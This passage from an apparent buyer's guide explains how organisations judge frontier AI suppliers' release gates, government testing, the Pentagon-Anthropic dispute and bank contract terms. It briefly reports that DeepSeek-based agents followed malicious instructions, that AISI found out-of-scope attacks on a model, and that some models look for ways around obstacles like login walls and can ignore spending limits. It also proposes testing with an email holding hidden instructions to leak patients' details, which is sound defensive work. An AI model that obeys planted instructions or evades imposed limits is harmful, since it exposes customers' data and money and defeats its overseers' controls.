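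That right would be useful against a supplier that refuses all inspection, but it is hard to exercise with frontier models. If a refused applicant sues after two years, the supplier may have withdrawn the model that helped with the decision. A department should agree in advance how long the supplier will keep old versions available for testing. Those tests would show how the old model behaves, but the department would still need separate evidence about the supplier's process for releasing it.

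### What government testers can tell a buyer

AISI in Britain and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test frontier models. They mostly rely on suppliers' cooperation and focus on severe risks, such as hacking and biological weapons. They can be very useful to a buyer because their staff have skills, and sometimes access, that few customers have.

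The purchasing department may not see the results. AISI's figures on Astra's out-of-scope attacks reached customers because OpenAI included them in its system card. None of the buying rules described above entitles a department to the full results, but it can ask the supplier to let the testers share them. A refusal would be worth recording.

CAISI sometimes publishes its own comparisons. In September 2025, it reported that agents built on the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. A company choosing an agent to read incoming email could use that result directly. But CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, so the company should also try to reproduce the result on its own tasks.

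A second American order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, has more to do with release decisions than Order 14434. It sets up classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities, administered by the National Security Agency, and a period for reviewing models before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). TechTarget reports that the government gets up to 30 days of early access. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require licences or advance clearance. But TechTarget warns that companies with federal contracts may come to treat participation as an unofficial requirement.

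Thirty days would be longer than some outside testers get, but the workload could be heavy. Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 within 84 days. If each had received a full 30-day review just before release, one team would have spent 90 of 114 days on Anthropic's models alone. The results would be classified, so they would be of little use to most buyers. If a supplier says only that its model went through the review, the claim gets a D.

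### Why a government test is not a certificate

A certificate confirms that a product or organisation met a stated requirement. AISI tests models for dangerous behaviour, but it has no general pass mark that would make a model fit to buy. It also does not always test the service on sale. For example, it ran the July exercise without the suppliers' safeguards.

The business magazine Raconteur suggests that AISI can give a model a "trusted vendor" stamp, and compares the institute to a body that sets safety standards for power tools. The comparison is too generous because a supplier can change a frontier model's safeguards a week after the test, while a drill stays the same after it passes. Raconteur is right that AISI does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation, and that the organisation still has to test its own use.

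Buyers should ask which version the government tested, for how long, with which safeguards, and what the supplier changed afterwards. Those changes are the best evidence about the supplier's process. If AISI found a way around a safeguard and the supplier delayed the launch to repair it, the delay shows that the supplier's release gate worked. If the supplier launched on schedule and repaired the fault a month later, the buyer should ask who accepted the risk.

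Government buyers also have to check that the tests apply to their version of the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard that records risk scores but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. A public system card that reports results with the commercial safeguards on would therefore be a poor guide to Claude Gov. The commercial version can also be too restrictive for an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

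### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government had vetted Anthropic extensively before the company's dispute with the Defense Department. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In June 2025, Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation, and a month later Anthropic won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for defence work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

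In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a firm from defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

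The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced a ban on defence contractors doing business with the company. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

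Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

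On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law defines the risk with words such as "sabotage", "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that these words imply ill intent, and Judge Karen Henderson agreed in her dissent. The two judges in the majority instead looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On that reading, a supplier can count as a risk because it openly enforces a contract term that the department considers too restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling will deter other companies from defence work.

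Thayer (2026) makes a serious practical argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. A commander who plans around a model needs to know that its maker won't object halfway through an operation.

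Judge Lin's findings weaken that argument as it applies to the model already in use. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the department and could not directly see how the department used Claude. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The argument is stronger for future versions, which Anthropic could decline to provide or could train differently.

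Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the exclusion under the 2018 Act stands, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

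### Safety process or permitted use?

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk, but the court records give buyers no reason to lower the company's score for safety process. The department's complaint was about which uses Anthropic would allow, not about any release gate, test record or incident report. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and did not call the model unsafe or insecure. Whether a supplier accepts every lawful use does not show how carefully it tests its models.

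Permitted uses can still depend on safety evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and said the proposed limits came from how the models behave and fail. His argument is partly about test results, so a buyer can ask which tests Anthropic ran and what result would change its position. If Anthropic could answer both questions, that would be good evidence that its testing affects its decisions. Its objection to mass surveillance rests more on law and values. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but fixing that alone would not settle whether the government should have such a tool.

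The refusal is also weak evidence that Anthropic cares about keeping its promises, since it put a large agreement at risk to keep two published limits. But it may also have expected the refusal to win it other customers. And a company can keep its limits on military uses and still train a model on badly built exercises, as Anthropic did the same year.

Buyers should therefore record permitted uses, and the risk that a dispute over them interrupts the service, separately from process maturity. A hospital in Leeds probably needs only to note the Pentagon case, but a company that sells software to the US military has to take it seriously even if Anthropic's process earns the highest score, because the company could have to remove Claude from its products within months.

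## How does a buyer reach a decision on incomplete evidence?

Few buyers can call on government testers, and even a well-staffed buyer will still have some unanswered questions when it is time to sign. An invented example shows how a buyer can still decide. A regional bank with 300,000 customers wants an agent to handle about 20,000 customer requests a month. The agent would explain and refund fees, freeze lost cards, change contact details and make payments. Two suppliers, Kestrel and Heron, would sell their own frontier models directly to the bank at about the same price.

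### How much to investigate

For each of the agent's actions, the bank first asks whether a mistake could cause serious harm, whether the mistake would be hard to reverse, and whether the agent would act without anyone's approval. One yes calls for a light inquiry, two for a standard one and three for a full one.

| Action | Serious harm possible? | Hard to reverse? | Agent acts alone? | Inquiry |
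|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a fee | No | No | Yes | Light |
| Refund a $30 fee | Yes, in bulk | No | Yes | Standard |
| Freeze a card | Yes, if the customer is abroad | No | Yes | Standard |
| Change a phone number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Pay someone new | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Pay someone new after an employee approves | Yes | Yes | No | Standard |

In a light inquiry, the bank reads what the supplier publishes and tries the product on its own tasks. A standard inquiry adds the supplier's written answers and internal documents on all eight areas of the maturity scale. In a full inquiry, a specialist also checks records from releases that the bank picks.

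Changing a customer's phone number is risky, even though it looks like clerical work, because the bank sends security codes to that number. A fraudster who gets it changed can take over the account. One undeserved $30 refund hardly matters, but an agent that grants 5,000 of them over a weekend costs the bank $150,000.

An employee's approval justifies a lighter inquiry only if the employee has time to check what they are approving. Someone who approves 300 payments an hour has an average of 12 seconds for each.

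The most dangerous action the agent could take determines how thoroughly the buyer needs to investigate the whole purchase. This bank therefore needs a full inquiry, unless it is willing to keep the agent away from both phone numbers and payments.

### Why the average picks the wrong supplier

Before reading any replies, the bank writes down the lowest score it will accept in each area, for the same reason that suppliers should set thresholds before testing. It requires level 3 in four essential areas: evaluation of the version that ships, release gates, changes after release, and learning from incidents. These largely determine whether a bad update reaches customers' accounts and how long it stays there. Level 2 is enough in the other four.

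Without a minimum score in each area, a supplier can make up for a dangerous weakness with strengths elsewhere. Suppose one supplier scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 in five areas, and another scores 3 in all five. The first ranks higher, with an average of 3.4. But if the 1 is for its release gate, the bank has chosen a supplier that tests carefully and keeps good records but launches on schedule whatever the tests find.

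Giving the gate extra weight helps less than one might expect. If the gate has weight w and the other four areas share the rest, the first supplier scores

4(1 − w) + 1w = 4 − 3w,

which falls below 3 only if w is more than a third. Few purchasing teams would give one line of a scoring sheet a third of the marks.

### What the evidence can support

Both suppliers describe themselves generously, so the bank caps each score according to the evidence behind it. A supplier's statement (grade D) earns no more than level 1, an inspected document (C) level 2, tested records (B) level 3, and independent verification over a period (A) level 4. The bank gives each supplier the lower of the level it claims and the level its evidence supports.

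| Area | Minimum | Kestrel: claim and evidence | Kestrel: credited | Heron: claim and evidence | Heron: credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | 2 | 4, C | 2 | 3, C | 2 |
| Evaluation of the version that ships | 3 | 4, B | 3 | 3, B | 3 |
| Release gates | 3 | 3, D | **1** | 3, B | 3 |
| Safeguard testing | 2 | 4, B | 3 | 3, C | 2 |
| Changes after release | 3 | 4, C | **2** | 3, B | 3 |
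| Internal deployment | 2 | 3, C | 2 | 2, C | 2 |
| Learning from incidents | 3 | 4, B | 3 | 3, C | **2** |
| Independent challenge | 2 | 3, C | 2 | 2, C | 2 |

Kestrel averages 3.6 and Heron 2.8 on self-reported levels, but Heron is slightly ahead on credited levels, at 2.4 to 2.3. Neither can be approved yet, because Kestrel misses two of the essential minimums (in bold) and Heron misses one.

This rule can give a good supplier a low score because its lawyers are nervous about sharing evidence. Kestrel may well have an excellent release gate, and a credited level of 1 means only that the bank can't rely on it. The scores also depend on judgement, so two employees should score each supplier separately. If they disagree by a level and the difference would change the result, the bank should look for more evidence in that area instead of averaging the two scores.

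The bank now asks each supplier only for the missing evidence. Kestrel lets the bank's specialist compare its change log with test records, which raises its rating for changes after release to level 3, but it refuses to show any gate records. Heron opens its incident register, and the specialist picks ten cases. Three have no stated cause and nobody responsible for the repair, so Heron stays at level 2, though now with grade B evidence.

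Each supplier therefore misses one essential minimum. The bank has seen Heron's weakness and can plan for it, but it does not know whether Kestrel's gate is excellent, poor or nonexistent.

Kestrel did better in the product trial. It completed 96% of 1,000 test requests and Heron 93%, and nearly all the failures were harmless handovers to an employee. At 20,000 requests a month, choosing Heron means about 600 more handovers. If each takes six minutes and staff time costs $50 an hour, the bank pays about $36,000 a year for the weaker model. Suppose a bad release that corrupted customers' accounts would cost $1 million to put right. Kestrel's advantage then disappears if its process makes such a release more likely than Heron's by

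36,000 / 1,000,000 = 3.6 percentage points a year.

The bank can't measure a difference that small. It would need good evidence to rule one out, and Kestrel has declined to provide it.

### What banks told their regulators about refusals

Kestrel replies that no customer sees its gate records and refers the bank to its system card. The contract would be worth $400,000 a year to a company with revenue in the billions, so the bank can't expect an exception just because it asked.

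The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026) addresses this problem. The association produced it with three other US groups: the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the American Fintech Council and a standards group called the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards. They published the paper on 22 May, after a roundtable earlier that month, according to ICBA's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026). Anthropic took part in the roundtable, along with JPMorgan Chase, Capital One, the core provider Fiserv, and current and former officials. The organisers promised not to attribute comments, so readers can't tell what Anthropic said, and the paper warns against treating attendance as endorsement.

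The groups argue that banks depend on a handful of cloud companies and model developers and can't credibly threaten to leave. Banks often fail to get test results, performance data or audit rights. Even a supplier acting in good faith may not be able to fully explain how its model was developed or how it will behave, because modern AI systems are opaque and change continuously. Examiners then demand documents that don't exist and miss risks that appear only once the system is running.

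The groups ask regulators not to criticise a bank for failing to obtain information that no supplier will provide. They want due diligence to focus on the most serious risks, and they put more weight on what happens after the contract is signed. They propose that banks monitor suppliers continuously and build "circuit breakers", meaning controls, contract rights and backup plans that let a bank detect a failure, isolate the system and switch to another supplier or to manual work.

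For this bank, a circuit breaker could be a rule that stops the agent after 40 changes of phone number in an hour, when ten is normal. It could also depend on people. Suppose the agent changes 300 accounts a day and staff check 100 of the changes at random. If an update gives each change a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of finding at least one error on the first day is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

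If the update makes only one change in a thousand wrong, that chance is under 10%, and it rises to only about 63% after ten days. Checks like these catch sudden, widespread failures but are poor at catching rare ones, and a payment to a fraudster may be gone before anyone looks.

The argument for circuit breakers is therefore strongest where a bank can undo the damage, such as when a model starts writing bad summaries. It is a weak reason to stop asking about release gates. The groups themselves describe real-time monitoring as fairly new and still developing. They deny wanting lower standards, but they represent banks and financial technology companies that would benefit from more forgiving examiners.

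Another of their requests would be a mistake for frontier AI. They want regulators to confirm that a bank only has to oversee the firms it contracts with and check how those firms manage their subcontractors. That is sensible when the subcontractor is a payroll company's cleaning contractor. But if a bank buys a chatbot from a software company that uses Kestrel's model, only Kestrel has a release gate, and the proposal would not require anyone at the bank to ask about it.

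### Pressing harder

McKenzie (2026) takes a tougher line in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, arguing that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making methods they did not design and can't inspect, so they need to ask their suppliers hard questions.

Much of the evidence that banks are weak buyers comes from smaller banks' dealings with their core providers. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) cites a survey that found the three largest core providers served more than 70% of US deposit-taking institutions in 2022. The largest alone served 42%. Community banks complained of long contracts, high exit costs and fees for using their own data. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) describes how the risk of using such a provider can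 become a risk of depending on it.

A bank buying its first agent is in a better position because it has no old system to replace and more than one supplier can do the job. Its position will weaken once the agent is connected to every account and staff have forgotten the old procedure, so the bank has to make any demands of the supplier before it signs the contract.

The bank can make its request easier to grant. It could ask Kestrel to show one gate record that the bank chooses on a video call, without sending a copy. It could accept a letter from an auditor who has read several records, or make the request together with other banks. It should also tell Kestrel that the agent will never be allowed to make payments without this evidence. A salesperson can raise that with a manager more easily than a complaint about transparency.

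Published rules help too. Participants in the roundtable said they get further with suppliers when they can cite specific passages in the 2023 interagency guidance, and they worried about losing that leverage. That worry was justified, given the lists that the agencies' September proposal leaves out. The four groups also suggested that banks report uncooperative suppliers to regulators, who could use the pattern of reports to decide which firms to examine directly. The groups think a credible warning might change suppliers' behaviour before any examination, but a bank signing this winter can't count on that.

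The bank should reject a supplier if the refusal concerns an essential area, the agent's mistakes would be hard to reverse, and another supplier is good enough. All three conditions apply to Kestrel. If Heron did not exist, the bank could still buy from Kestrel and limit the agent to actions that need only a light inquiry.

Kestrel turns down the video call as well, and the bank chooses Heron.

### Narrower permissions and a second supplier

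Heron still falls short on incidents. The bank can partly make up for that with compensating controls, which should reduce the damage from a slow or incomplete repair.

| Action | What the agent may do at first | The bank's own control |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a fee | Answer alone | Staff read 50 answers a week |
| Refund a fee | Refund up to $30 alone | The payment system stops refunds at $3,000 a day |
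| Freeze a card | Freeze it alone | The customer can unfreeze it in the bank's app |
| Change a phone number | Prepare the change | The customer confirms through the old number, and the change takes effect after 24 hours |
| Pay someone new | Prepare the payment | An employee approves it, and the total can't exceed $20,000 a day |

The limits belong in the bank's own systems. The agent can ignore an instruction not to spend more than $20,000, and some models look for ways around obstacles, as Anthropic's did with login walls. If the payment system enforces the limit, the agent can't lose more than $20,000 a day through new payments, however badly Heron runs its releases.

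With the 24-hour delay, a customer can usually stop a change that was previously hard to reverse. The delay will annoy honest customers who have lost their old phones and now have to visit a branch. The bank could remove some of these controls later if Heron reaches level 3 on incidents and the agent has worked well for a year.

Kestrel can still be useful as a second supplier. The bank keeps a small contract with it and runs the same 200 test requests on both models every month. If Heron's service stopped, the bank would use Kestrel to explain fees, and employees would take over payments and phone numbers. A light inquiry is enough for this limited role, so the missing gate records matter much less. A second supplier protects less against misbehaviour than against outages, because models from different companies can share a fault, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it recreated its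 July incident.

### Sharing the investigation

If 50 banks each send Heron a specialist to read the same ten incident files, 49 of the specialists are duplicating work. The May paper therefore proposes a "common app", a standard set of information that suppliers would provide once for all banks. Each bank could then focus on questions that depend on how it would use the AI.

A small certification scheme already exists for financial technology companies. In March 2026, the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards (CFES) announced that four firms had qualified to certify companies against its standards. One of them, FS Vector, is the advisory firm that houses the coalition. A buyer should ask who checks FS Vector's work, though this connection doesn't make its certificates bad.

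The FDIC has a larger plan for voluntary certification. In 2020, it asked for views on certifying both suppliers and models. The draft term sheet *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), dated 21 July, returns to the idea and describes a public-private body, BISDO. BISDO would write standards, independent assessors would test suppliers against them, and a related programme would issue certificates and list them in a registry. Banks and suppliers could choose whether to take part, and absence from the registry would not count against a supplier.

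A certificate could cover a single model, and assessors could test controls and review incidents, complaints and repairs. This might give hundreds of small banks grade B evidence that none of them could obtain alone. But the draft does not specify which changes would trigger a new assessment. That matters little for a payroll service, but a frontier model may have a successor within weeks. Without a good rule for reassessment, a certificate would soon cover a model that customers no longer use.

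Under the draft, regulators would accept a bank's reliance on a certificate when it takes on a supplier and would not penalise that choice. The certificate would not protect the bank over how it manages the supplier afterwards. The draft uses "circuit breaker" to mean regulators' power to suspend a certificate in an emergency, which differs from the term's meaning in the May paper.

Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) reports that the FDIC is expected to provide the initial funding. The law firm asks whether certificates will become compulsory in practice and whether the body will have the expertise to certify the newest technology. In *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, Mittal (2026) welcomes the plan but argues that it can't account for the risks that arise when two companies work together.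 In this purchase, one such risk is that a customer has lost the old phone, a case no assessor at Heron would think to test.

A body with a similar purpose, the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, launched in late November. *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (Jaeger, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The American Fintech Council is a founding member, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Morrison Foerster says the agencies' September proposal would also recognise that banks can use standard-setting bodies, joint ventures and the work of outside auditors to manage these risks.

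Until one of these schemes covers frontier models, a few banks could split the cost of one specialist, but they would need the supplier's permission to share the findings. Community banks told the OCC that non-disclosure agreements already stop them from comparing core providers' prices, services and contract terms. This bank should therefore strike out any clause that would stop it from discussing its assessment with regulators or with other banks that have signed similar agreements.

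### What to put in the contract

The bank turns its unanswered questions into contract terms. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) recommends doing this with each finding, so that a security gap becomes a security commitment and a known limit of the model becomes a test the model must pass before the customer accepts it. It also recommends that customers ask whether they will get advance notice of updates, whether they can test a new version first, and what happens to the old one.

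The comparisons in the last column come from laws and practices described earlier, apart from Anthropic's notice period.

| Subject | What the bank asks for | What it could accept | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of new models, changed safeguards and new rules for passing requests to another model, with test results | Notice on the day, with the right to return to the previous version | The US General Services Administration's clause requires notice within seven days of some harmful changes |
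| Fixed versions | One named version for 12 months, then 90 days with the old and new versions side by side | 60 days side by side | Anthropic's documentation in 2025 promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model |
| Incident notice | 24 hours from the first internal alert, including misbehaviour by the model | 72 hours | New York will require developers to tell the authorities of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
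| Audit reports | Every new SOC 2 report, and a yearly check of gate and incident records | A signed summary from the auditor | Illinois will require published summaries of yearly audits from 2028 |
| Exit | No penalty if the supplier breaks a notice term or access stops for ten days; data and logs back within 30 days in a usable format | A reduced penalty, with the same terms on data | Community banks report high costs for leaving core providers |

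The bank should treat a supplier's public terms as a first offer and compare them with this table on the day it negotiates. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic let developers request dated versions of their models, so asking for a fixed version is not unusual. Suppliers can edit their web pages at any time, so if the contract only links to the terms, the bank may be agreeing to future changes it hasn't seen. The bank should attach a dated copy and state that the signed contract overrides it.

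A fixed version also has drawbacks, because the bank will miss improvements, perhaps including repairs to the model's behaviour, and the supplier can still change the filters around the model. The contract should therefore let Heron make urgent security repairs at once, provided it tells the bank the same day. No notice period would have helped customers of Fable 5, who lost access because of a government order, so the bank still needs its second supplier and its employees.

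Heron is more likely to fail on incident notice than on any other term, because a supplier can't report what it hasn't noticed. Compensation may not cover the buyer's loss. If Heron limits its liability to one year's fees, it will pay no more than $400,000 towards a $1 million repair.

### Signing

The May paper recommends that, when information is missing, banks may accept an appropriate level of residual risk with senior managers' involvement. This bank's chief risk officer signs a one-page record. It might read:

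> We chose Heron for its tested release records, although Kestrel completed more requests in our trial. Heron does not investigate every incident properly. We accept this for 12 months because the agent cannot change a phone number or pay someone new without a person's confirmation. We will review the decision sooner if Heron misses an incident notice, replaces the model, or withdraws our access to its records.

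The expiry date matters because temporary exceptions easily become permanent. If Heron is still at level 2 after a year, somebody has to sign again and explain why.

The bank signs in the fourth month. It spent most of that time waiting for replies, and while it waited it built the payment limits, which it would have needed with either supplier.

### What a small buyer can do in a day

A dental practice with 12 employees can't send a specialist anywhere. Suppose it wants an agent to answer patients' emails and book appointments. It can still make a reasonable decision in one working day:

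1. **One hour:** List what the agent could do, and remove anything that is hard to undo. The agent may offer appointments, but it may not delete records or give advice about medicines.
2. **Two hours:** Find out which model the product uses and read the parts of its system card on failures and known limits. Search for recent incidents. If the seller can't name the model, choose another seller.
3. **One hour:** Send the seller three questions. How will we hear about a new model? Does misbehaviour by the model count as an incident? May we see the latest SOC 2 report, including the exceptions? Record the answers and any refusals.
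4. **Two hours:** Try 30 invented emails, including an angry patient, a patient in severe pain and a message with hidden instructions to reveal other patients' details.
5. **One hour:** Set the agent's permissions, write down how to switch it off, and check that the receptionist can run the appointment book without it.

The 30 emails can reveal an obviously unsuitable product, but they can't show that a good one is safe, since even 30 perfect answers are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. For the first month, the receptionist should therefore read every reply before the agent sends it. The practice should also save the 30 emails and rerun them whenever the seller changes the model.
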